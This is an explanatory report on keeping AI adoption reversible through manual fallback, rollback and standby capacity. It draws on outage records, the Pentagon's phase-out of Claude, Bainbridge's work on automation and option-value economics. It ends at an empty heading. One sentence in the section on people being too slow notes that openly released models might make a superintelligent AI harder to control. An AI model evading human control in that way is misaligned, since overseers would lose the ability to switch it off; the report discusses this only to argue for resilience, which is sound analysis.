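# Keeping AI adoption reversible: manual fallback, rollback and the cost of standby capacity

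## Why it gets harder to stop using an AI system

Adopting an artificial intelligence (AI) system is reversible if the organisation can go back to doing the work another way, at a cost it can bear and soon enough to be useful. Most organisations could do this on the day the system arrives, while the staff who did the work are still there and the old forms are still available. Some years later, the same organisation may have no other way of doing the work, even though nobody decided to give one up.

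Long before the current generation of AI, airlines, chemical plants, power grids and hospitals automated work that people must sometimes take back at short notice. Much of the knowledge about how to keep a return to manual work possible comes from them. Today's AI adds a complication because many organisations rent it over the internet from a few suppliers and don't control the machines or the terms.

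### Three reasons for stopping

An AI system can become unusable because it is unavailable, it misbehaves, or someone with the power to withdraw it does so. These causes differ in how much warning they give and how long they last.

Unavailability is the most familiar reason for having to stop using an AI system. On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the main US AI services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, failed at overlapping times. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI traced its outage to a routing error and fixed it in about half an hour, but more errors followed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, blamed an infrastructure fault. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours. Nobody had confirmed a common cause. As Walker noted in *Widespread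 AI outage underway* (2026), outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. A firm that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT may have had neither for part of that morning.

A misbehaving AI system can be hard to stop because it keeps running while giving bad results. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but one of its inputs there was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Everyone notices an outage within minutes,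 but with a failure like this, somebody has to notice that the output is wrong and then persuade colleagues to switch off a system that appears to work. The people best placed to notice are those who can still do the job unaided.

An AI system can be withdrawn while it is working well, and the consequences can last a long time, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows. The US Department of Defense had used Claude in classified work since 2024, and Claude was the only AI model authorised for that work until early 2026. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on limits on its use for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the president told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using the company's products. The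 Pentagon had six months to phase them out. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Six months was too short for the Pentagon to stop using Claude. Part of the difficulty was Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it contained multiple prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). After the deadline had passed, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved off Claude and that Maven had moved months before (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with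 *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), which cites BBC sources as saying that Claude was still in use in early October, including in operations against Iran. By 12 October the department had confirmed that it had stopped using Claude.

The change took about seven months, even with a presidential order behind it. The department only switched suppliers, moving its work to other companies' models, including ChatGPT and Grok. Its analysts never had to work without AI, which would probably have been harder.

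### Fallback, rollback, standby capacity and reversibility

A hospital might use AI to check each scan as it arrives and move suspected strokes and bleeds to the top of the list for radiologists, the doctors who read the scans.

A **fallback** is whatever does that work, at a full or reduced level, when the AI system is off or staff cannot trust it. In a **manual fallback**, people do the work without the AI. For example, an experienced staff member reads the request forms and puts the urgent patients first. Other fallbacks don't need an experienced person, such as an older program that could sort the scans by the urgency code the referring doctor typed in.

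**Rollback** is narrower and means returning a technical system to an earlier version or state. If Tuesday's update makes the software miss bleeds, the IT department can reinstall Monday's version. Rollback doesn't help if the supplier's data centre has failed, or if the supplier has ended the contract and with it the right to run Monday's version.

**Standby capacity** is the people, equipment or contracts that the hospital pays for mainly to have them ready when needed, such as an extra person on the night rota who can sort scans by hand. **Reversibility**, the broadest of these terms, is the ability to undo a decision or an adoption at bearable cost and in time to matter. A hospital may have a fallback that works well for a weekend, but its adoption is still irreversible if it could never again staff the queue by hand for a year.

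### How dependence builds

The hospital gradually comes to depend on the software without anyone intending it, through ordinary decisions, most of which look sensible at the time.

Staff usually lose practice first. Those who used to put the queue in order now glance at the software's ordering, and newcomers never learn to do it from scratch. Later, when an experienced member of staff retires, the queue seems to run itself, so the manager leaves the post empty or turns it into a different job. That saving may well have been part of the business case for buying the software.

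Meanwhile, the hospital rewrites its procedures around the tool. Instruction sheets refer to the software's priority score, and staff no longer write down why a scan is urgent. Managers sometimes encourage this kind of change deliberately. One US official told Vincent about a rule that staff may not bring a product into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn.

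Rewriting procedures is hard to object to, because much of the benefit of AI comes from it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul David's history of factory electrification, in which electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. A factory rebuilt in that way could not easily have gone back to steam. If AI follows the same course, an organisation that keeps its old procedures so that it can return to them will forgo much of the benefit it bought the AI for.

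The organisation loses its old equipment and records next, often in a tidy-up. The licence for the earlier sorting program lapses, and somebody throws out the log of how people ranked past cases, which was the best material for training newcomers and checking the software.

Finally, partners come to rely on the new speed. The emergency department plans its beds on the assumption that an urgent result arrives in 20 minutes, and neighbouring hospitals send patients because they expect the same. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home covered work that would take four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, but if it is even roughly right, an office that returned to the slower system would do about a twelfth as much work in the same time, while its clients still expected the faster pace. The hospital could restore all its internal processes and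 still let down people outside who had planned around the software.

These losses take different amounts of time to repair, and an organisation can reverse an adoption only about as fast as it can repair the slowest of them. A supplier's outage or a bad update takes hours to fix. Bringing back an older program or a paper form takes days or weeks, provided somebody kept a copy. Rebuilding workflows around a different model took the Pentagon about seven months. Replacing skilled staff takes longest. A radiologist trains for around five years after medical school, so a hospital that has let its own staff shrink cannot hire enough replacements within the year it needs them if other hospitals in the country have done the same. Replacing equipment that its manufacturer no longer makes can take as long. These last two estimates are inferences from training and purchasing times, and the Pentagon's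 experience does not test them.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why lost practice matters. It covers process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. The operators' remaining job is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

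Operators who only monitor an automated process can lose the skill to run it by hand. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the finer points of timing, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people readily recall what they use often, and this knowledge develops only by acting and seeing what happens. When the automation fails, the operator must take over with these weakened skills, even though handling a process that has gone wrong takes more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn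 to get this feel, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

Monitoring the computer is little easier. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. If the company installed the computer because it decides better than a person, the person monitoring it also has no good basis for judging its decisions.

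Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An organisation that tests its fallback successfully in the early years may therefore learn little about how well it would work a decade later. Frequent breakdowns at least give operators practice, so the most successful systems, which seldom need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

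This argument has some studies behind it, but it was made about processes that can run out of control in minutes or less. Sorting a queue of scans is less urgent, so someone who works slowly for the first hour does limited damage. Bainbridge's point about easy and hard work applies better to scans. If the software handles every routine scan and passes on only the doubtful ones, staff see few of the ordinary scans that teach people what an odd one looks like.

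### Why the case for resilience needs a fallback

Fallback also matters to a larger dispute over how governments should handle AI. One approach is to restrict access to powerful systems through export controls, licences or bans on releasing models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a mistake and would put the effort into resilience instead. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that enforcement would take unprecedented international coordination. They add that restriction would leave many applications depending on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them.

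In *Resilience*, legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) define the term in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It has two dimensions, which are how well the system limits the extent and severity of harm when something goes wrong and how well it recovers. When a storm hits a local electricity network, the first is reflected in how many homes lose power and the second in how soon the company reconnects them. A manual fallback for the scan queue limits harm by keeping urgent patients moving while the software is down. It can also help recovery by giving engineers time to repair the software properly.

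Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three other tools. Risk analysis estimates dangers in advance, precaution holds a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe, and liability makes those responsible pay afterwards. An organisation prepares resilience measures beforehand but uses them only once harm has occurred. This approach suits technologies whose dangers nobody can predict, and it lets people go ahead with them in the meantime. They give AI as an example of a technology best handled this way, through monitoring and "kill switches" that can disable a harmful application.

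Marchant and Stevens write that less precaution may be necessary if a sound and effective resilience system is in place. If a hospital cannot sort scans without its software, staff will be afraid to switch it off because that also does harm, and a faulty system may keep running for weeks. If fallbacks exist mostly on paper, the argument for adopting AI freely and dealing with problems as they arise loses one of its premises. Marchant and Stevens also accept that the case for precaution is much stronger where the likely harm is serious and irreversible.

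Narayanan and Kapoor are also optimistic because they expect AI to spread slowly in safety-critical work, which would give organisations time to see dependence coming. The Pentagon, which began classified use of Claude in 2024, had about two years. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted an official on the "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they relied on one software provider "without another alternative". Their analysis excludes military AI, so this case does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but a hospital manager would still be unwise to count on having decades to prepare.

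### If people are too slow or too weak

If AI becomes far more capable than people, manual fallback may stop working, because people without AI could be too slow to be useful or unable to do the work at all.

Bainbridge accepted long ago that people react too slowly to be the fallback for some processes. She held that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Manual fallback is also impossible when software can do something people cannot. If it finds signs of disease that no radiologist can see, for example, practice cannot preserve a human alternative because none ever existed.

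Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such tasks are few. They grant that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, and that reactor control needs superhuman speed, though narrow automatic tools supply it while people keep overall control. Elsewhere they expect human limits to matter much less. In 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now, they predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Their broader claim also gives only limited support to manual fallback, because it compares AI with people who have AI to help them, and in a manual fallback people have to work without it.

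How widely this concern applies depends on what the fallback has to achieve. If it had to match the AI's output, it would fail in more and more fields as AI improved. The hospital only needs a fallback that keeps most of the stroke patients near the top of the list until the software is back. A slow method that does this is worth having even if the software would have found every one of them. Where a service depends on work that only AI can do, people can't be the fallback, and it will have to be something else, perhaps a simpler automatic system or a safe shutdown.

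All of this assumes that people can switch the AI off. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of the resilience measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Keeping people able to do the work carries no obvious risk of that kind, but it costs money every year, even when the manual fallback isn't needed.

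## What it is worth paying to keep a decision reversible

Money spent on a fallback looks wasted in any year when the AI works. A hospital that pays an extra person so it can still sort scans without the AI could have spent that salary on patients, and its finance director will ask what the salary buys. Economists worked out an answer in the 1970s for decisions about wilderness and later extended it to factories. Several economists have applied it to AI since 2024.

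### Option value comes from learning

Suppose a government must decide whether to build on a stretch of wild land. If it builds, it cannot restore the land, but if it waits, it can still build next year. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation compares the expected benefits of building with those of leaving the land alone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this calculation undervalues preservation, because by next year the government may know more about what the land is worth, and it can use that knowledge only if it has not yet built. Henry (1974) made the same point in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

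Environmental economists call Arrow and Fisher's credit quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older "option value", the premium that people who dislike risk would pay to keep a choice open. Quasi-option value applies even to people who don't mind risk. From here on, **option value** means the value of being able to change a decision after learning more.

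Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment, most fully in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Pindyck explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms mostly cannot recover what they invest, but they can usually delay and wait for news about prices and costs. Such a firm is like the holder of a financial option, who has the right to buy a share at a fixed price but need not do so yet. Investing uses up that right, so the investment has to earn enough to make up for losing it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how this approach relates to the earlier work on wilderness, since both give flexibility a positive value when decisions are uncertain and irreversible.

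Most of the literature on option value is about delaying a decision, but an organisation considering AI can also adopt it now and pay to keep a way back. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to human skill: retained skill has option value when it allows a useful response to later events, and the benefit may be far larger in some circumstances than in others.

### A two-period example

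An organisation is considering an AI system that would save it 10 units of money in each of two periods. With probability p, the system proves unsuitable at the end of the first period, perhaps because the supplier withdraws it or staff find that its results are bad. The organisation then loses 60 in the second period if it cannot revert, or pays 5 to revert if it has kept the ability to do so. Keeping that ability costs 3 in the first period.

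Without standby, the organisation saves 10 in the first period. In the second, it gains 10 with probability 1 − p or loses 60 with probability p, so the expected value over both periods is 20 − 70p. With standby, it gains 7 in the first period, then gains 10 or loses 5 with the same probabilities, for an expected value of 17 − 15p. Standby is the better plan when p exceeds about 5.5%.

The organisation could also wait one period. If the flaw would come to light anyway, for instance at other organisations, the organisation can see whether the system is sound before deciding whether to adopt it in the second period. Waiting is then worth 10 − 10p.

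| Chance that the AI proves unsuitable | Adopt without standby | Adopt with standby | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.6 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| 5.5% | 16.2 | 16.2 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| 40% | −8 | 11 | 6 |

When p is 20%, being able to reverse the decision is worth 11 before the cost of standby, because it gives a one-in-five chance of avoiding a loss of 55. When p is 40%, an organisation without standby should not adopt at all, so the benefit of standby is that it makes adoption worthwhile. Waiting is better than adopting without standby once p passes about 17%, but in this example it is never better than adopting with standby, because standby is cheap. If standby cost more than 9, waiting would be the better choice at a p of 20%.

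Now suppose that nobody learns anything between the periods. The system may be doing harm, but the evidence appears only when the second period is over. At p = 0.2, carrying on has an expected value of −4, while reverting costs a certain 5. The organisation carries on, just as it would have done with no way back, so the way back is worth nothing and the 3 is wasted. (Above about 21% it would do better to revert blindly. But it could have planned that on the first day, so the gain owes nothing to learning.)

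Most organisations are somewhere between these cases. If staff have a 50% chance of noticing an unsuitable system in time, being able to revert is worth 5.5 at p = 0.2, and standby is worth its cost only when p is above about 11%. The sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases shows how easily a hospital could be in this position. Checking the AI's output and keeping a standby each make the other more valuable.

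### How much standby to buy

An organisation has to choose how much standby to keep, such as one extra person on the night rota or three. The rule is to add capacity until the yearly cost of one more unit equals the expected hours of shortage in a year multiplied by the loss the unit would prevent in each of those hours. Power system planners use a version of this rule to decide how much spare generating capacity to have.

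Suppose, for illustration, that a unit costs $80,000 a year and each hour the service is a unit short costs $20,000. A unit costs as much per year as 4 hours of shortage, so adding units saves money until the expected shortage falls to 4 hours a year.

Suppose the service would be short for 30 hours a year with no standby, 12 hours with one unit, 5 with two and 2 with three. The third unit would be useful in the 5 hours when two are not enough, preventing a loss of $100,000, so it is worth its $80,000 cost. A fourth would prevent a loss of only $40,000, so the organisation should buy three and accept 2 hours of shortage a year. That decision can be hard to defend during a shortage, so it helps to write down the reasoning beforehand.

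The calculation assumes that the standby works. If people are so out of practice that they do only half the work, each unit of standby prevents a loss of $10,000 an hour, and the tolerable shortage rises to 8 hours. An organisation with poor standby that followed the rule blindly would buy less of it, when paying for practice may be better. Standby that fails in the same event as the AI is worth nothing. The rule also assigns the same loss to every hour, although the tenth hour of a disordered scan queue probably does more harm than the first.

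An average can also hide rare, long interruptions, which can matter more than all the ordinary outages together. Ten three-hour outages a year add up to 30 hours. A 1% yearly chance of losing a supplier for seven months, about as long as the Pentagon took to stop using Claude, adds roughly 50 hours to the yearly average. But staff who can fill in for a night cannot keep it up for seven months, so an organisation should size its standby for the two cases separately. Grid operators similarly pay power stations to stay able to restart a dead network, and buy everyday reserves separately.

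### Why organisations are slow to go back

An organisation that finds its new AI disappointing will often keep it for a long time, and this can be a reasonable decision. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, described the same pattern for firms in general. They wait to invest until the price of their product is well above its long-run average cost, and when the price falls, they absorb losses for long periods before closing.

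Switching costs money in both directions. Suppose it costs 50 to move to AI and another 50 to move back, and the organisation borrows at 10% a year. Even if it knew the future exactly, it would adopt AI only if that saved more than 5 a year, and would switch back only if the AI cost over 5 a year more than the old method. Between those points, it keeps the method it already uses. An organisation that adopted AI to save 8 a year would therefore keep it even if it came to cost 4 a year more than the old method.

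Uncertainty widens the gap between the conditions that justify adopting AI and those that justify returning to manual work. A manager who waits may avoid paying for a switch that next year's prices would make pointless, so adoption and return both need a larger advantage than a calculation that ignores uncertainty would suggest. The gap can be wide even when switching costs are small. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that what an organisation does depends on its past as well as on current conditions.

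Standby capacity narrows the gap by making it cheaper to stop using the AI. Ignoring uncertainty, if returning to the old method costs 10 instead of 50, the organisation goes back when the AI costs just over 1 a year more than the old method. It can also adopt sooner, because a mistake costs less.

Giving up AI tends to get harder over time because skills decay. Lambiotte (2026) models this mathematically in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. Each person in a large population works either with AI or with their own skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Practice raises that skill, and relying on AI erodes it. People tend to copy others who are doing better. A population of experts adopts AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1, the value of expert work. Once everyone uses AI and has lost the skill, the population returns to unaided work only if the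 value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32, at the settings Lambiotte mainly uses. The first people to stop using AI produce almost nothing while they relearn, and they may give up before anyone copies them.

The speed of relearning determines the point of return. When people relearn twice as fast, that point rises from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster skill loss doesn't move it, but a smaller share of AI users is then enough to tip the population into dependence. Lambiotte also temporarily raised the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as a supplier might by cutting prices. About 16 rounds at the higher value were enough to leave the population using AI afterwards. If people reconsider their choice once a week, that is about four months of low prices.

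These results come from equations and simulations, with no data from workplaces. The skills in the weekly version adapt in about five weeks, far faster than in radiology. A hospital manager can also order a return to manual work, whereas people in Lambiotte's model change only by copying others and a little random experimentation. The manager would still have to accept poor output while staff relearn. One finding may be useful for standby capacity. In a typical case, skill held by people who still worked without AI did about three times as much to bring about a return as the same skill held by AI users, who kept losing it. That favours keeping some people in regular manual practice over relying on what everyone remembers. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a related model in which practice during AI-assisted work keeps people's skill above a minimum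 level, and the trap disappears if that minimum is high enough.

### Economic models of adopting AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known economic model of AI adoption when harm may be irreversible. In the model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and they continue to suffer the damage. Society learns about this risk only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

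In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors cannot switch back. The best course is to adopt slowly at first and then faster, reaching full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and after almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Faster growth justifies a longer delay in this example because a more powerful technology does more damage, and because most of the benefit lies in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

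Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption rule multiplies the expected loss by the chance of being unable to switch back. If every sector could switch back, each should adopt as soon as the new technology produced more than the old. In the slower-growth case, changing the share of stuck sectors in their formula from half to a quarter brings full adoption after about 34 years, and changing it to a tenth brings it after about 22. On these assumptions, paying to keep ways of switching back would let society adopt decades sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the right values for such a model are hugely uncertain, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates.

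Much depends on the assumption that people learn simply as time passes. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption about wilderness, with information arriving whether or not anyone built there. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead used a two-period model in which harm comes to light only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Under that assumption, if society can undo adoption, it should adopt AI faster than it would with nothing to learn. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, damage of 4. Over a single period, it is worth using only if the chance of harm, p, is below 25%. But full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and society continues only if it proves harmless. Without discounting later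 benefits, the expected value over both periods is 2 − 5p, so the trial is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm.

Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, optimists should start more slowly than they otherwise would, in case they discover a problem once they can't go back, while pessimists who would otherwise stay out may do well to adopt a little to learn more. How much an adopter can learn beforehand depends on the flaw. A hospital can test on stored scans whether software misses bleeds, but it will probably discover only in use that its staff have stopped looking carefully.

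*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning about a technology both by using it and by waiting. It assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, and that the firm in charge cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success. In this model, the regulator's best policy is to cap how far the firm can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. An organisation could apply this idea by limiting the share of its work that moves to AI each quarter.

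Firms can also get stuck with a dated system. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper by a venture investor, compares deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting. The firm cannot recover what it spends on installation. A system installed today captures only some of the later improvement in AI, so expecting faster progress can be a reason to wait. For example, if today's system would capture 40% of the improvement and there is a 70% chance that adopting later will be worthwhile, faster progress adds more to the value of waiting than to the value of deploying. This ignores anything the firm would learn from deployment. A pilot beats waiting only if what the firm learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs. The paper leaves out the choice that did best in the two-period example, which was to deploy fully while paying to keep the decision reversible.

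*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that can keep workers involved in a task that AI does better. Their involvement lowers output now but leaves them more skilled for the times when the AI fails. How much output the firm should give up depends on how often the AI will fail. How well the AI performs when it works makes no difference, at least while workers cannot move to a competitor. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm involves workers less.

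The cut can be abrupt. In the paper's illustration, the AI fails 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second, and the firm invests in its least skilled workers. Changing 35% to 30% in the formula ends the investment completely, because skilled workers also cost more in wages. The cut-off depends on the numbers used, but a firm following this logic could drop its fallback after a modest improvement in the AI. Singh and colleagues count only the output lost while the AI is down. If failures become half as frequent but each does twice the damage because more work depends on the AI, standby is worth as much as before.

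### Forgone benefits, guessed probabilities and old methods

Arguments about option value can obscure what an organisation loses by waiting. In the two-period example, it gives up a saving of 10, which at low values of p is far more than the information is worth. Irreversibility is also not always a reason to hold back. Arrow and Fisher's conclusion holds for all-or-nothing choices, but economists have found exceptions where a decision-maker can invest a little more or less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect is more general than most of them recognise, though it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

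Money spent on standby is itself hard to recover. If the AI turns out to be sound, the organisation does not get back what it spent training people to work without it. It should therefore compare the cost of standby with the expected benefit, as with any other investment, and sometimes standby will not be worth the cost.

The probabilities are mostly guesses. Nobody has a long record of AI suppliers withdrawing their products, and past failures of older models may be a poor guide to newer ones. A break-even figure helps because managers need only judge whether the probability is above or below it. If their guesses run from 10% to 40%, they don't need to agree on a number, because standby is worth its cost at any probability above 5.5%. If their guesses run from 1% to 10%, the calculation doesn't settle the decision, and it would be misleading to suggest that it does. The loss of 60 and the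 cost of reverting are also guesses, though an organisation can measure the cost of reverting by trying it.

Quiet years also make a fallback look less necessary. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance that one is coming from 20% to about 8%. That reasoning is correct if a disaster would have had a fair chance of appearing by then. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who doesn't know how a technology's harms will come to light, or whether anyone can learn of them in advance. The worst case for this regulator is a developer who hears no bad news and grows just optimistic enough to continue. Their remedy is a limit that the regulator can raise on its own evidence, but not because of good news that reaches only the developer. The model still assumes that the developer and the regulator start from an agreed probability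 of harm, which someone has to guess.

Ending the standby may also be irreversible. An organisation that keeps its standby can still drop it next year if the AI continues to do well. If it drops the standby now and the staff leave, it may be unable to restore it. The extra value that Arrow and Fisher give to keeping a choice open therefore counts in favour of the standby, and a single year in which p looks slightly too low is a weak reason to give it up.

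Standby can, however, lock in old methods. Staff whose jobs depend on the manual process have a reason to defend it, and a long maintenance contract for the old scan-sorting program gives the hospital a reason to keep its data in the old format. The bigger cost may be that the hospital never redesigns its procedures. In the two-period example, if keeping the old procedures also forgoes 4 of savings in the first period, the total cost of standby is 7, and it is worth buying only if p exceeds about 13%. The hospital can limit this cost by paying for the ability to produce the necessary output without the AI, using whatever method is now cheapest.

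## Finding what must keep running without AI

An organisation that wants to pay only for the output it needs without AI must first work out what that output is. It can do this by listing its essential services, identifying the customers who cannot wait, and setting a target for what they must receive. It then maps what each service depends on, decides in advance what will trigger a switch away from the AI, and names the people who may order the switch. If a hospital, for example, starts from a list of its AI tools instead, it may protect the tools that are easiest to list.

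Security agencies have written the most detailed official version of this procedure, to prepare for cyberattacks. On 5 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify, which, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026), encourages operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for isolation and recovery. The initiative concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. CISA wants operators to assume that in a conflict their internet, telecoms and suppliers will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to these computers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that operators should be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months".

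CISA (2026) followed this on 28 July with more detailed guidance, published jointly with Australian and other partners. In it, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its partners set out six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service.
2. Identify the critical customers and set a target for what they must receive.
3. Group systems by how critical and how exposed they are.
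4. Map every connection to the vital systems.
5. Build points where staff can cut those connections.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

An AI model that a company rents over the internet is one of those outside connections, so a plant that can run in isolation can also run without that model. AI on the plant's own machines would keep running after the plant disconnected, even if it were faulty, so the operator needs a separate plan for switching it off. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries issued in December, covers AI directly. Both documents are voluntary, although the July guidance often uses "must".

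### Essential services, critical customers and the service target

An essential service is something people outside the department need. For the hospital in the earlier examples, that means getting patients with strokes and bleeds to a radiologist quickly, and sorting the queue of scans is only one way to do it.

The July guidance gives military sites and lifeline services as examples of critical customers. A power company's list might include a hospital and a waterworks. The radiology department's list would include the emergency department and any neighbouring hospitals that send it urgent patients, but probably not the clinic that ordered a routine knee scan.

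A **service target** is the minimum output that must continue without AI and how long it must continue. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest using physical units, such as megawatts of power or millions of gallons of water a day. The hospital could set its target in minutes. The target should depend on when delay starts to harm patients, even if the emergency department plans beds around getting urgent results in 20 minutes. If doctors judge that harm starts at 40 minutes, the target could be that a radiologist sees every scan for a suspected stroke or bleed within 40 minutes and every other scan within a day.

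Meeting a target like this may take little staff time. Suppose 40 scans arrive during a ten-hour night and a trained person needs three minutes to read each request form and place the scan in the queue. That is two hours of work, which one person could fit around other duties.

### How long the AI may be unavailable

The target also needs a duration, and recent interruptions give some idea of how long to plan for. Most of the detailed records concern Claude because Anthropic posts updates during each incident and several tracking sites copy them, so the records do not show whether Claude fails more often than its competitors.

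Most of these outages lasted no more than a few hours. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) lists a minor outage of about an hour on 3 September 2025. On 25 February 2026, two models gave errors for almost two and a half hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026). Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) records a second fault that evening, which took 22 minutes to resolve and also affected the government version of Claude.

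The two longest incidents came in the same week in March 2026. The first lasted 9 hours 10 minutes. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) shows that Anthropic applied a fix after about half an hour but was investigating again 81 minutes later. The second lasted 9 hours 46 minutes, and Anthropic blamed a slowdown in its internal network, according to a copy of its report in *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026).

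Claude's outage on 3 September 2026 lasted just under three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). ChatGPT's routing error occurred entirely within that period, according to the times Xinhua gives. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, counted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from US users. On 23 November, many Claude models gave errors for 1 hour 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

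Governments can cut off access for much longer. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and the next attempt returned an error with advice to use an older model, Opus 4.8. Even customers who heard about the order immediately had less than five hours before the cut-off.

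US customers lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls after 18 days. General access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access on those platforms separately.

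Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in both industries. The damage would probably have been greater if the models had been in use for a year. Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could switch to one of them. Switching would have helped less on 23 November, when the fault affected several generations and sizes of Claude at once.

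The hospital could reasonably set one target for three days without AI and another for several months. Over the longer period, it might accept slower routine scans or send some patients elsewhere.

### Mapping dependencies

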